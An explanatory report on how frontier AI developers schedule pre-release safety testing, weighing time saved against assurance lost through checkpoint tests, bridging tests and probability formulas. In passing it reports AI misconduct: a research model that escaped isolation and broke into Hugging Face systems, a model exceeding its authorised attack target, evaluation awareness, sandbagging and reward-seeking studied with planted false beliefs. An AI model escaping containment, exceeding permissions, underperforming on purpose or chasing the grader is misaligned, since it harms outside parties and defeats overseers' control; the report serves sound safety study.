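# Testing designs that reduce release delay for frontier AI models

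## The steps between the end of training and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases one, its own staff and some outside testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. If testing starts only after training ends, it delays the release. Developers, governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to shorten the delay: testing unfinished versions, handing over evidence in parts, agreeing on the tests beforehand, releasing to a few users first, approving with conditions, and settling access and staffing ahead of time. All of them risk losing some assurance, meaning justified confidence that someone would have found and dealt with a model's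 dangerous properties before they did harm.

The time each design can save depends on the usual order of steps and which steps have to wait for others.

### From pretraining to general release

Training has two parts. In pretraining, the developer trains a very large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing and code. The resulting network has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, and post-training makes it practical to work with. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned better grades. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a family of models in July 2026, describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which the company's models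 learn to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Much of what makes a model useful, and some of what could make it dangerous, therefore develops late in training.

Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a working model, so testers can question it and give it tools just as they could with the final version. The final version is the checkpoint that the developer decides to release.

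Developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. They also build safeguards outside the model: classifiers (programs that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous), monitoring of how people use the model, and rules on who gets access to what. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway, as well as automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Much of what developers build outside the model carries over from one model to the next, so engineers can prepare a good part of it before the last checkpoint exists.

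Then the company's own staff start using the model for real work. This is commercially convenient and also tests the model, sometimes revealing problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long stretches. Limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

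After staff use, developers give a model a limited release to a chosen group of customers, and then a general release. The gap between the two can be very short. OpenAI released its September 2026 flagship to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a preview period to continue testing the safeguards.

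### What the tests look for

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try hard to bring the ability out, and the effort they take varies widely. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that an attack would fail without, such as the ability to coach a novice through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation has novices attempt a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model improves their chances.

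Capability tests don't require finished safeguards. Refusals make testing harder, because the tester has to work out whether a model can't answer or won't. The tests don't need the finished model either and can be run on any late checkpoint, but the results may not reflect what the finished model can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Further reinforcement learning can also add abilities that the tested checkpoint lacked.

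Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access rules stop misuse. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers from the model, and increasingly have other AI models write them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Some of this testing can start early. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from attacks on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in service, and from a check that reruns jailbreaks testers found in earlier periods. But OpenAI notes that attacks on the model alone measure only one layer of protection. To test the full set of safeguards together, testers need the final model, or something very close to it, running with the same safeguards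 it will have when released to users.

Alignment tests examine a model's own tendencies when nobody has asked it to do harm, such as whether it deceives the user, exceeds its permissions or hides a failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and staff use, and adversarial audits of the model's behaviour. One fixed evaluation gave a model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether it went beyond the target it was authorised to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time on this test and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated.

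Of the three, alignment tests probably lose the most value when testers run them on an early version of the model. Post-training shapes a model's behavior until the end, and a late change made for an unrelated purpose can alter it. Monitoring during training gives early warning of problems, but testers have to test the final model to find out which ones remain.

### Who does the testing

The developer carries out most of the steps between the end of training and release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company measures dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's legal structure, quotes trial testimony by the committee's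 chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

Private evaluators also test models. METR, a nonprofit research group, mainly tests how much a model can accomplish without human help, including in AI research. Apollo Research specialises in deceptive behaviour, and it examined GPT-5.6 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. SecureBio covers biology.

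Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on dangerous capabilities and safeguards since late 2023, and for GPT-5.6 it tested the model's alignment and safeguards, and how easily the model could be monitored. Its American counterpart is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A government body may have knowledge about weapons and attackers that a company lacks, but that does not make its approval a certification of the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI judged the science too new for an outside evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

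### How long outside testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. GPT-4's timeline supports this contrast, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before its release, though it did not publish how long each expert had access.

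For later models, the public record consists of scattered sentences in system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, quotes many of them. An AI model drafted the compilation and a person spot-checked it. The table gives a selection, with the original source of each figure.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time | Original document |
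|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" by METR's account | OpenAI's system card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, from four weeks before release | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
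| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISSI (then CAISI) | One week, with at least two to three days of attacks by experts | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | OpenAI's system card |

These figures support the newspaper's account for GPT-4.5 but fit it less well for later models. METR received its GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before release, according to its own page on the model, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Its seven days of access left almost no time for a finding to change anything before release. But METR had two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini that same April, and longer with GPT-5 in the summer. Access periods then became shorter again, at least at Anthropic. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026,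 twelve days before the launch, and gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

These cases are too few to establish a trend. Companies choose which durations to disclose, and many models had outside tests with no published dates. Testing time can also be shorter than the access period, since a tester who gets a model seven days before launch may have to finish on the fourth day. Still, the record shows that between late 2024 and spring 2026, outside groups often worked in windows of about a week, on versions that could differ from the one the public received. The US government now asks for voluntary access up to 30 days before release, which would be longer than any window in the table.

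Developers have meanwhile expanded their own testing. OpenAI called its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 more intensive than for any earlier release. A large automated search makes up for some lost calendar time because many machines can attack a model at once. It helps less when an evaluator has to design a new experiment, run it, and explain an odd result.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

Most of what outsiders know about the order of internal checks comes from the developers, and OpenAI's account is unusually specific. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment (release). A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 covers the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*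 (2026).

OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got around its isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review done only at release would have come too late to prevent this.

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave, and it trains the model without an internet connection. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, it must undergo tests of alignment and monitorability. Monitorability is how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving, for example by reading its written reasoning. Some tests check for specific failures, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay recorded sessions from Codex, the company's programming agent, to see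 how the new model would have acted. Classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons must also be running by then, in the same configuration the public will get.

Staff use increases the risk because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a period of restricted use before most staff could use the model as a coding agent.

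For the review before release, 日本時事新聞 lists a wider set of alignment and safety evaluations, new automated attacks on the most advanced models, a published system card, and a second review of monitoring alerts from staff use. The most capable models also undergo outside testing at this point. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, and OpenAI commits to stopping training or withholding the release if the evidence is insufficient.

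This arrangement moves much of the testing earlier. Alignment tests come before staff use the model, and the classifiers used for the public release run inside the company first. Outside testing still happens during the last review. However, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have recently started work inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators.

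### Why late testing holds up a release

Each step depends on the one before it. The developer learns from capability tests how strong the safeguards have to be. Under the OpenAI framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Testers can't attack those safeguards until engineers have built them and connected them to the model, and reviewers can't decide until they have the results. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only shortening a step on it brings the release forward. If capability testing doesn't start until the final checkpoint is ready, every later step is delayed too.

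Failures lengthen the process further, because a fix requires another test, and developers can't schedule these repeats in advance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November models, describes one such case. OpenAI saw that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the threshold at which they refuse high-risk requests, which partly mitigated the problem.

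The length of the tests is uncertain for a similar reason. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme that starts with automated tests lasting a few days. Concerning or surprising results then trigger slower work by experts, which can take up to several weeks. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it means that the models with the most to find take the longest to test, and at the end of training nobody knows whether a model will need the slower work.

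Developers feel the delay more as they release more often, because a month of testing is a larger share of a development cycle that lasts a few months than of one that lasts two years. In 2025 OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and so deploy them more frequently.

Few developers plan to leave everything until training ends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation at set times during training, as well as before and after deployment, among the features that developers' published policies share. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the company's top level of hacking capability. Further tests had confirmed this by 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the release followed two days later. If OpenAI had first considered the possibility in September,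 it would have had to start work then on the stronger safeguards that this level requires.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run begins, to reduce the burden. At that stage, developers can identify the likely routes to harm, write the tests, and decide which results would count as dangerous. Attacking the assembled safeguards and running the last alignment tests must wait until after training, because both require the finished model.

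## How to measure the time saved and the assurance lost

Some tests have to wait for the finished model, but how long they delay its release depends partly on how the developer schedules the other steps. Project planners can work out how much time a schedule change saves with the critical path method, which engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. Working out how much assurance is lost is harder, and two short formulas help.

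### The critical path and an invented schedule

The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), a manual for judging project schedules, adds the idea of float to that of the critical path in its chapter *Ten Best Practices*. Float is the time a step can slip before the finish date moves, and steps off the critical path have some. Speeding up a step that already has float gives it more float but doesn't change the finish date.

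We can use the schedule below to compare designs. All its numbers are invented. It starts on the day training ends, and each step begins only after the previous one ends.

| Step | Length | Weeks after training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access for outside testers | 2 weeks | 1–2 |
| Agreeing the tests | 1 week | 3 |
| Capability tests | 4 weeks | 4–7 |
| Safeguard tests | 2 weeks | 8–9 |
| Review and decision | 2 weeks | 10–11 |

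The capability tests include a study with human participants that takes all four weeks. The other capability tests finish in two, so the study alone takes up the last two weeks.

Four weeks for capability tests is generous by recent standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Real developers also overlap some of these steps, but the schedule is simple enough to show where a saving comes from.

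If engineers automated the quicker capability tests so that they took two days instead of two weeks, release would still come after eleven weeks, because the safeguard tests have to wait for the human study. The quicker tests could already finish two weeks late without delaying release. Shortening the study by a week would bring release forward by a week.

### Four ways to shorten the path

A developer can start a step earlier by running it on an unfinished model, as in checkpoint testing. The step takes as long as before, but some of it now happens before training ends. This works only if the steps it depends on also start earlier. In the invented schedule, testers can't begin work on a checkpoint until they have access to it and know which tests to run.

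Another option is to start the safeguard tests in week 6, while the human study is still running, and release the model after nine weeks. But the safeguard testers would then start before they know everything the model can do. If the study shows that the model helps novices more than expected, engineers may have to strengthen the safeguards and testers may have to repeat their work in weeks 8 and 9, which would eliminate the saving. If the chance of that is one in four, the average saving is one and a half weeks. GAO's chapter on *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* similarly warns that overlapping activities, which planners call fast tracking, can reduce quality and introduce risk when the activities ideally belong in sequence.

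Some work doesn't need the model, so people can do it before the model is ready. Lawyers can settle the terms of access during training, and testers can write their questions and recruit participants. In the invented schedule, this could save up to three weeks, the time that access and agreement take. It usually reduces assurance only a little, because testers still examine the finished model.

Finally, a developer can postpone a step until after release. If it postponed the safeguard tests, the model would go out after nine weeks, which saves as much time as running them alongside the study. But reviewers would have to decide without the results that parallel testing would have given them, and users would have the model while testers were still looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

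All four keep the amount of testing the same and change when it happens. GAO also lists more direct methods, such as adding staff or reducing the scope of the work. Adding staff can speed up a step, but GAO warns that quality may suffer if the extra staff are less experienced. Reducing the scope of a safety test removes some of the evidence it was meant to produce.

After any change, planners have to work out the critical path again, because a different step may now determine the finish date. Once the safeguard tests run at the same time as the last two weeks of the study, shortening only one of them to a week saves no time, because the review still has to wait for the other. For the same reason, the time saved by combining two designs doesn't always equal the sum of what each saves alone.

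### The chance of releasing an undetected danger

Assurance about a frontier model depends largely on how likely the tests are to miss something. If p is the chance that the model about to be released has a particular danger, and s is the chance that the tests find the danger if it is there, then

chance of releasing an undetected danger = p(1 − s).

For example, if p is 10% and s is 80%, the chance of a bad release is 2%. A faster design that lowers s to 70% raises that chance by half, to 3%. The better the original tests were, the larger the proportional increase from a given drop in s. Lowering s from 95% to 90% doubles the chance.

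Safety arguments tend to end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the decision-maker still has to ask how likely that claim is to be true. Expressing the answer as a probability helps a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough safety work.

Nobody can measure p or s precisely for a frontier model. Pollanen (2026) notes in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that to estimate how often a test misses bad models, evaluators need a set of models already known to be good or bad. Such a set would be very hard to assemble for something like help with a new biological weapon. The formula is therefore better for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for stating how safe a particular release is.

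Counting the tests doesn't give s either. Pollanen considered a flawed model that takes 20 tests, each of which misses the flaw 30% of the time. If the tests err independently, the model passes all 20 about once in 29 billion tries. If they tend to miss the same flaws, with a correlation of 0.3 between the underlying scores, it passes about once in a thousand. A developer who is short of time can increase the number of tests by replacing a slow human study with ten more automated benchmarks, but the new tests may all miss the same flaws.

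Test results also depend on the effort put into each test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined how scores change with the amount of computing a model can use while working on a task. It covered six frontier models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine, along with results from two sets of cybersecurity tests. A model may fail a task because it ran out of computing, so tests with a small allowance can miss abilities that appear only with a larger one. Limited staff time has a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed.

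### Exposure after release

Some designs let testing continue after release, so there also has to be a way to measure how much harm a late discovery allows. A simple measure is

exposure = number of users × weeks until the developer cuts off access.

If a million people have a dangerous model for four weeks, exposure is four million user-weeks, compared with 8,000 if only 2,000 people have it. Those weeks include the time it takes testers to find the problem, managers to decide what to do, and engineers to withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download, it can't cut off access, and exposure has no upper limit.

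Expected exposure is the probability of releasing an undetected danger multiplied by the number of people exposed and the length of the exposure. For example, a 2% chance of exposing a million people for four weeks gives an expected exposure of 80,000 user-weeks.

Exposure is a rough guide to harm because users differ. A thousand vetted hospital researchers are less worrying than a thousand anonymous accounts, and one capable attacker may be enough for a disaster. Exposure also leaves out harm before release, such as when an OpenAI research model with no public users broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

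### Five ways assurance can fall

The tested model may differ from the released one. Further training can change the model, and changes to the system around it can matter as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term "configuration drift" for cases where the model stays the same but a company adds a tool, loosens a filter or swaps in another classifier. The test results then apply to a system that nobody is using. Longer testing doesn't automatically solve this, because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, leaving testers with a version too different from the one released.

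The tests may cover fewer risks, or cover some of them thinly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold for concern is 5. With fairly weak tests spread evenly along the scale, the chance of never noticing that AI systems had crossed the threshold was just under 10%. When the tests became much weaker above level 6, it rose to 40%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a gap in testing just above the threshold can make a missed crossing much more likely. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an assessment of a few weeks can catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, but not those that take sophisticated effort to bring out.

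Testers may lose independence, which gives everyone else less reason to believe the published result even if it doesn't change what the testers find. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR good access by the field's standards, providing the final checkpoint and a version without safety restrictions. But METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers can't tell from the post alone whether that review changed anything.

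A test run after release may be just as likely to find a problem as the same test run before release. In that case s stays the same, and the loss appears in exposure, because the problem may cause harm before the test finds it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence throughout a system's life, so tests after release do contribute to it, but they can't undo harm that has already happened.

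The power to stop a release may weaken. The first formula covers only dangers that the tests miss, but dangers that testers find and managers ignore also reach users. If s is 80% and the developer acts on three out of four warnings, it finds and deals with only 60% of dangers. With p at 10%, the chance of releasing one is then 4% rather than 2%. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, and say that people commonly dismiss early warnings as false alarms when a deadline is tight. A company has more reason to dismiss warnings if it has announced a launch date or already has customers paying to use the model.

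### A design that saves three weeks but tests a weaker model

Suppose a developer starts the four weeks of capability tests three weeks before training ends, using the latest checkpoint, and doesn't repeat them on the final model. It sets up access and agrees on the tests before that. When training ends, one week of capability tests is left, followed by two weeks of safeguard tests and two of review. The model is released five weeks after training ends instead of eleven.

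Testing the checkpoint accounts for only three of the six weeks saved. The developer could have saved the other three by arranging access and tests early, then testing the final model and releasing it after eight weeks. The lost assurance should therefore be weighed against only the three weeks saved by using the checkpoint.

In the first formula, p is the chance that the final model is dangerous, because that is the model the developer will release, and s is the chance that tests on the checkpoint reveal a danger in the final model. It is easy to use the checkpoint's own p by mistake. A weaker model is less likely to be dangerous, so p might be 6% for the checkpoint rather than 10%. With s still at 80%, the chance of an undetected danger would appear to fall from 2% to 1.2%, as if the design saved time and also made the release safer.

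The model by Bova and colleagues gives an idea of how far s might fall. In it, tests always come back negative for a level of danger that the AI system hasn't reached. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they miss a crossed threshold is e^(−kd), where k is their sensitivity and d is how far the system has gone past the threshold. Say the tests miss the danger in the final model 20% of the time. On a checkpoint that has gone only half as far past the threshold, they miss it about 45% of the time (√0.2), and the chance of releasing an undetected danger rises from 2% to about 4.5%. If the checkpoint hasn't crossed the threshold at all, the tests can't find the danger, and the chance of releasing it undetected is the full 10%.

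An ability can be missing from one checkpoint and present in a later one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked a basic skill, copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, as small public models were trained. One of them, OLMo-2, lacked the skill after a billion tokens (fragments of text) but had it by 21 billion. An internal mechanism that the skill depends on had already formed at a billion tokens, so a tester who knew what to look for would have had some warning. These are small models early in training, and the result doesn't show how often a dangerous ability appears in the last three weeks of work on a frontier model.

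A checkpoint can also seem weaker than it is. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that early checkpoints are worse at following instructions, and that the ranking of the same checkpoints changed with the method of fine-tuning and scoring. It recommends trying several methods and taking each checkpoint's best score. This helps testers find what a checkpoint can already do, but it can't reveal abilities the model hasn't learned yet.

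The value of the design therefore depends on the result. If the checkpoint is dangerous, the final model probably is too, and the developer has three extra weeks to build stronger safeguards. There are exceptions, since one of the small models partly lost its copying skill late in training. A reassuring result is much less useful, but it is the one the developer would rely on to release the model early.

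The developer could compensate by limiting exposure. In the case where the risk rises from 2% to 4.5%, expected exposure for a million users over four weeks goes from 80,000 to about 180,000 user-weeks. To bring it back to 80,000, the developer could start with about 450,000 users or be able to cut off access in under two weeks. That would be reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, but it would do much less against a single attacker with a biological weapon, who might be among the first 450,000. For that kind of danger, the developer needs to raise s again, for instance with a bridging test (a short test on the final model to check whether the checkpoint's results still hold). If the bridging test takes a week and the safeguard tests have to wait for it, the design saves two weeks rather than three.

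## Testing checkpoints before training ends

A developer can keep slow capability tests from delaying release by running them on a checkpoint while training continues, then running a bridging test when training ends. How much assurance the developer loses this way depends on which checkpoint testers use, how hard they try to bring out its abilities, and how much the model changes after that checkpoint.

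### Choosing which checkpoints to test

Developers can schedule tests by computing used, by time or by a jump in benchmark scores. Under a compute rule, they run new tests whenever the computing used in training has grown by a set multiple. This suits pretraining better than post-training, where a modest amount of computing can add a lot of ability. A time rule, such as testing every three months, is easy for outsiders to check, but a model that improves quickly could gain a lot of ability before the next test. A score rule ties testing directly to improvement, but it works only if the benchmark is still hard enough to measure that improvement.

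Few developers have committed to any of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Only Anthropic set testing intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on testing frequency because they set no regular schedule. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may test more often than they promise.

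The AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model still in training overtakes the best existing model on general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar use of "leading indicators", which are automated measurements that developers can take throughout training with few resources. One is perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next token of a text. Testers can measure it on scientific writing before the model follows instructions well enough for an ordinary benchmark. A large departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to look more closely, and so is an unexpectedly poor result, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

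The most important choice for shortening release delay is which checkpoint will be the last to get the full set of tests. An earlier checkpoint gives testers more time, but more training happens after it. A four-week study can finish by the end of training only if it uses a checkpoint from at least four weeks before then. OpenAI released major models in July, September and November 2026, and at that pace the last four weeks could include much of the post-training that separates one model from the next.

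Testing a checkpoint of unknown ability also carries some risk, as OpenAI found when a research model broke out of an internal hacking test in July 2026. Testers can reduce the risk by starting with tests that give the model little opportunity to act, such as multiple-choice questions, and adding tools only if the results are unremarkable.

### Bringing out a checkpoint's full ability

Because a checkpoint can seem weaker than it is, testers may fine-tune it on similar tasks, try many prompts, connect it to software and let it reason for longer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a version with fewer refusals for testing, and possibly training it further in the dangerous skill. Attackers may also get around refusals or fine-tune a model, so a test that stops at the first refusal would underestimate what they could do. The Forum also advises testers to work closely with the post-training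 team.

Testers can imitate some of the remaining training by fine-tuning a checkpoint. If a few days of fine-tuning make it good at troubleshooting virology experiments, the finished model may well be good at that too. The imitation is imperfect because a long run of reinforcement learning can improve general skills, such as planning, that a short fine-tune wouldn't.

Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies said little or nothing in their written commitments about how fine-tuning, tools and other later improvements affect their assessments. Microsoft, one of the two highest-scoring companies, promised to retest models at least every six months to keep up with such improvements.

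### Leaving a safety margin

Testers then compare the checkpoint's results with a danger threshold minus a safety margin. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is a score of 80% on some test, earlier models gained up to 10 points between a similar checkpoint and release, and users' better prompting added up to 5 more in the following months. Testers would then assume that any checkpoint scoring 65% or more may become dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers estimate conservatively how abilities might change between later checkpoints, and it recommends leaving room for better techniques because techniques often improve rapidly after a release.

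A margin based on past models may be too small if the developer has changed its training methods. This error matters little when a model is far below the threshold, where relative assessments against an older model are most useful. Testers can complete these assessments within days. The Forum warns that, close to the threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score could reflect meaningful progress towards a dangerous ability. It adds that many developers also carry out a fuller assessment after a set performance increase or period of time, however distant the threshold seems.

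Relative assessments can also help with more capable models. If a new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards have made safe, the developer can argue that the same safeguards will be enough for the new one. Testers still have to check those safeguards on the new model, because the argument depends on them.

With a wide margin, the developer will treat some harmless models as dangerous. It may then build unnecessary safeguards, which will block some legitimate requests. But these safeguards won't necessarily delay the release, because engineers can prepare them while training continues.

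### The bridging test and its trigger

Once training ends, testers rerun some quick tests on the final model, using the same prompts, tools and computing allowance as they used for the checkpoint. If the results are close enough to the checkpoint's, the developer relies on the longer tests of the checkpoint. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers were exploring this approach but that the techniques were "not yet reliable".

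The AI Security Institute's lightest tier of testing, which takes one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, gives an idea of the time needed. The institute describes the accuracy of these light tests as low and considers it an open question how far they can replace heavier ones. This is the main weakness of a bridging test. If later training has made the model better at coaching a novice through laboratory work, automated questions may not reveal the change.

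The developer also has to decide what difference in scores will trigger a full retest, and should do so before seeing the results, when it has less reason to explain away an awkward difference. The choice depends partly on how much scores vary by chance. Suppose the checkpoint answered 60% of 200 questions correctly, and the developer will retest if the final model scores at least 5 points higher. If we treat every answer as an independent draw, a model that hasn't improved would trigger a retest about 15% of the time, and a model whose true score has risen to 70% would trigger one about 85% of the time. Raising the trigger to 10 points reduces false alarms to about 2%, but the improved model would then trigger a retest only half the time.

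With 2,000 questions and a 5-point trigger, both kinds of error almost disappear. Automated questions take little effort to run, so there is little reason to accept a noisy bridging test. More questions don't help, though, if none of them measures the ability that changed.

Some changes justify a retest regardless of the model's scores. The AI Security Institute lists new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and fine-tuning for a specific field as reasons to retest a released system. The same reasoning applies if a developer makes these changes between the checkpoint and the release.

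### How Anthropic used an earlier snapshot

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company generally tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. It then judges the risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users.

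The slow studies with people generally used an earlier snapshot trained without harmlessness safeguards. In one, experts tried to get help with chemical and biological weapons. In another, biologists paired with specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Several scores on automated tests for known biological weapons also came from the earlier snapshot, because refusals lowered the scores. Automated tests for novel weapons ran on the final model. This detailed account contradicts the card's summary of its findings, which states that every evaluation used the final snapshot.

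Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as "representative". The automated tests on the final model don't fully confirm this, because they measured the model's ability to model and design biological sequences, whereas the human studies covered advice, planning and judgment. A bridging test would have repeated some of the same tasks on both versions.

Whether the tested checkpoint matched the final model mattered little for known weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic had already decided to treat the model as able to give significant help with known weapons and to apply the corresponding safeguards, so higher scores wouldn't have changed the decision.

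The choice of version to test mattered more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also cited weak original ideas and poor judgment, but acknowledged that some of these problems may be more pronounced in the version without safeguards. The tested version may therefore have been less useful to an attacker than the finished model would be without its safeguards. Despite the reassuring result, Anthropic gave the new model the same expanded biology safeguards as its predecessor, which serves much the same purpose as a safety margin.

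The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the largest studies from individual releases. Developers could periodically run a simulated attack with human participants and apply the findings to models of similar ability. This would save even more time than testing a checkpoint, but the studied model could differ more from the released one.

### How a model's tendencies can change late in training

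Capabilities usually rise with further training, so testers can allow for some of the change by leaving a margin. Tendencies, such as a willingness to deceive, are harder to allow for because they can increase or decrease and may depend on the situation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one such tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to do what its developers want, or it can learn to do whatever it expects the grader (the scoring system) to reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The model's behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as it expects the grader to reward what the developers want.

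To separate the two, they gave models false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies tended to write in the style that they had learned the grader preferred, the researchers counted this as reward-seeking. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

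grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it.

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The second party matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might follow it to serve users, assuming they shared it.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader trended upwards during training, while gaps between the other authorities changed less. The rise was clear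 on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

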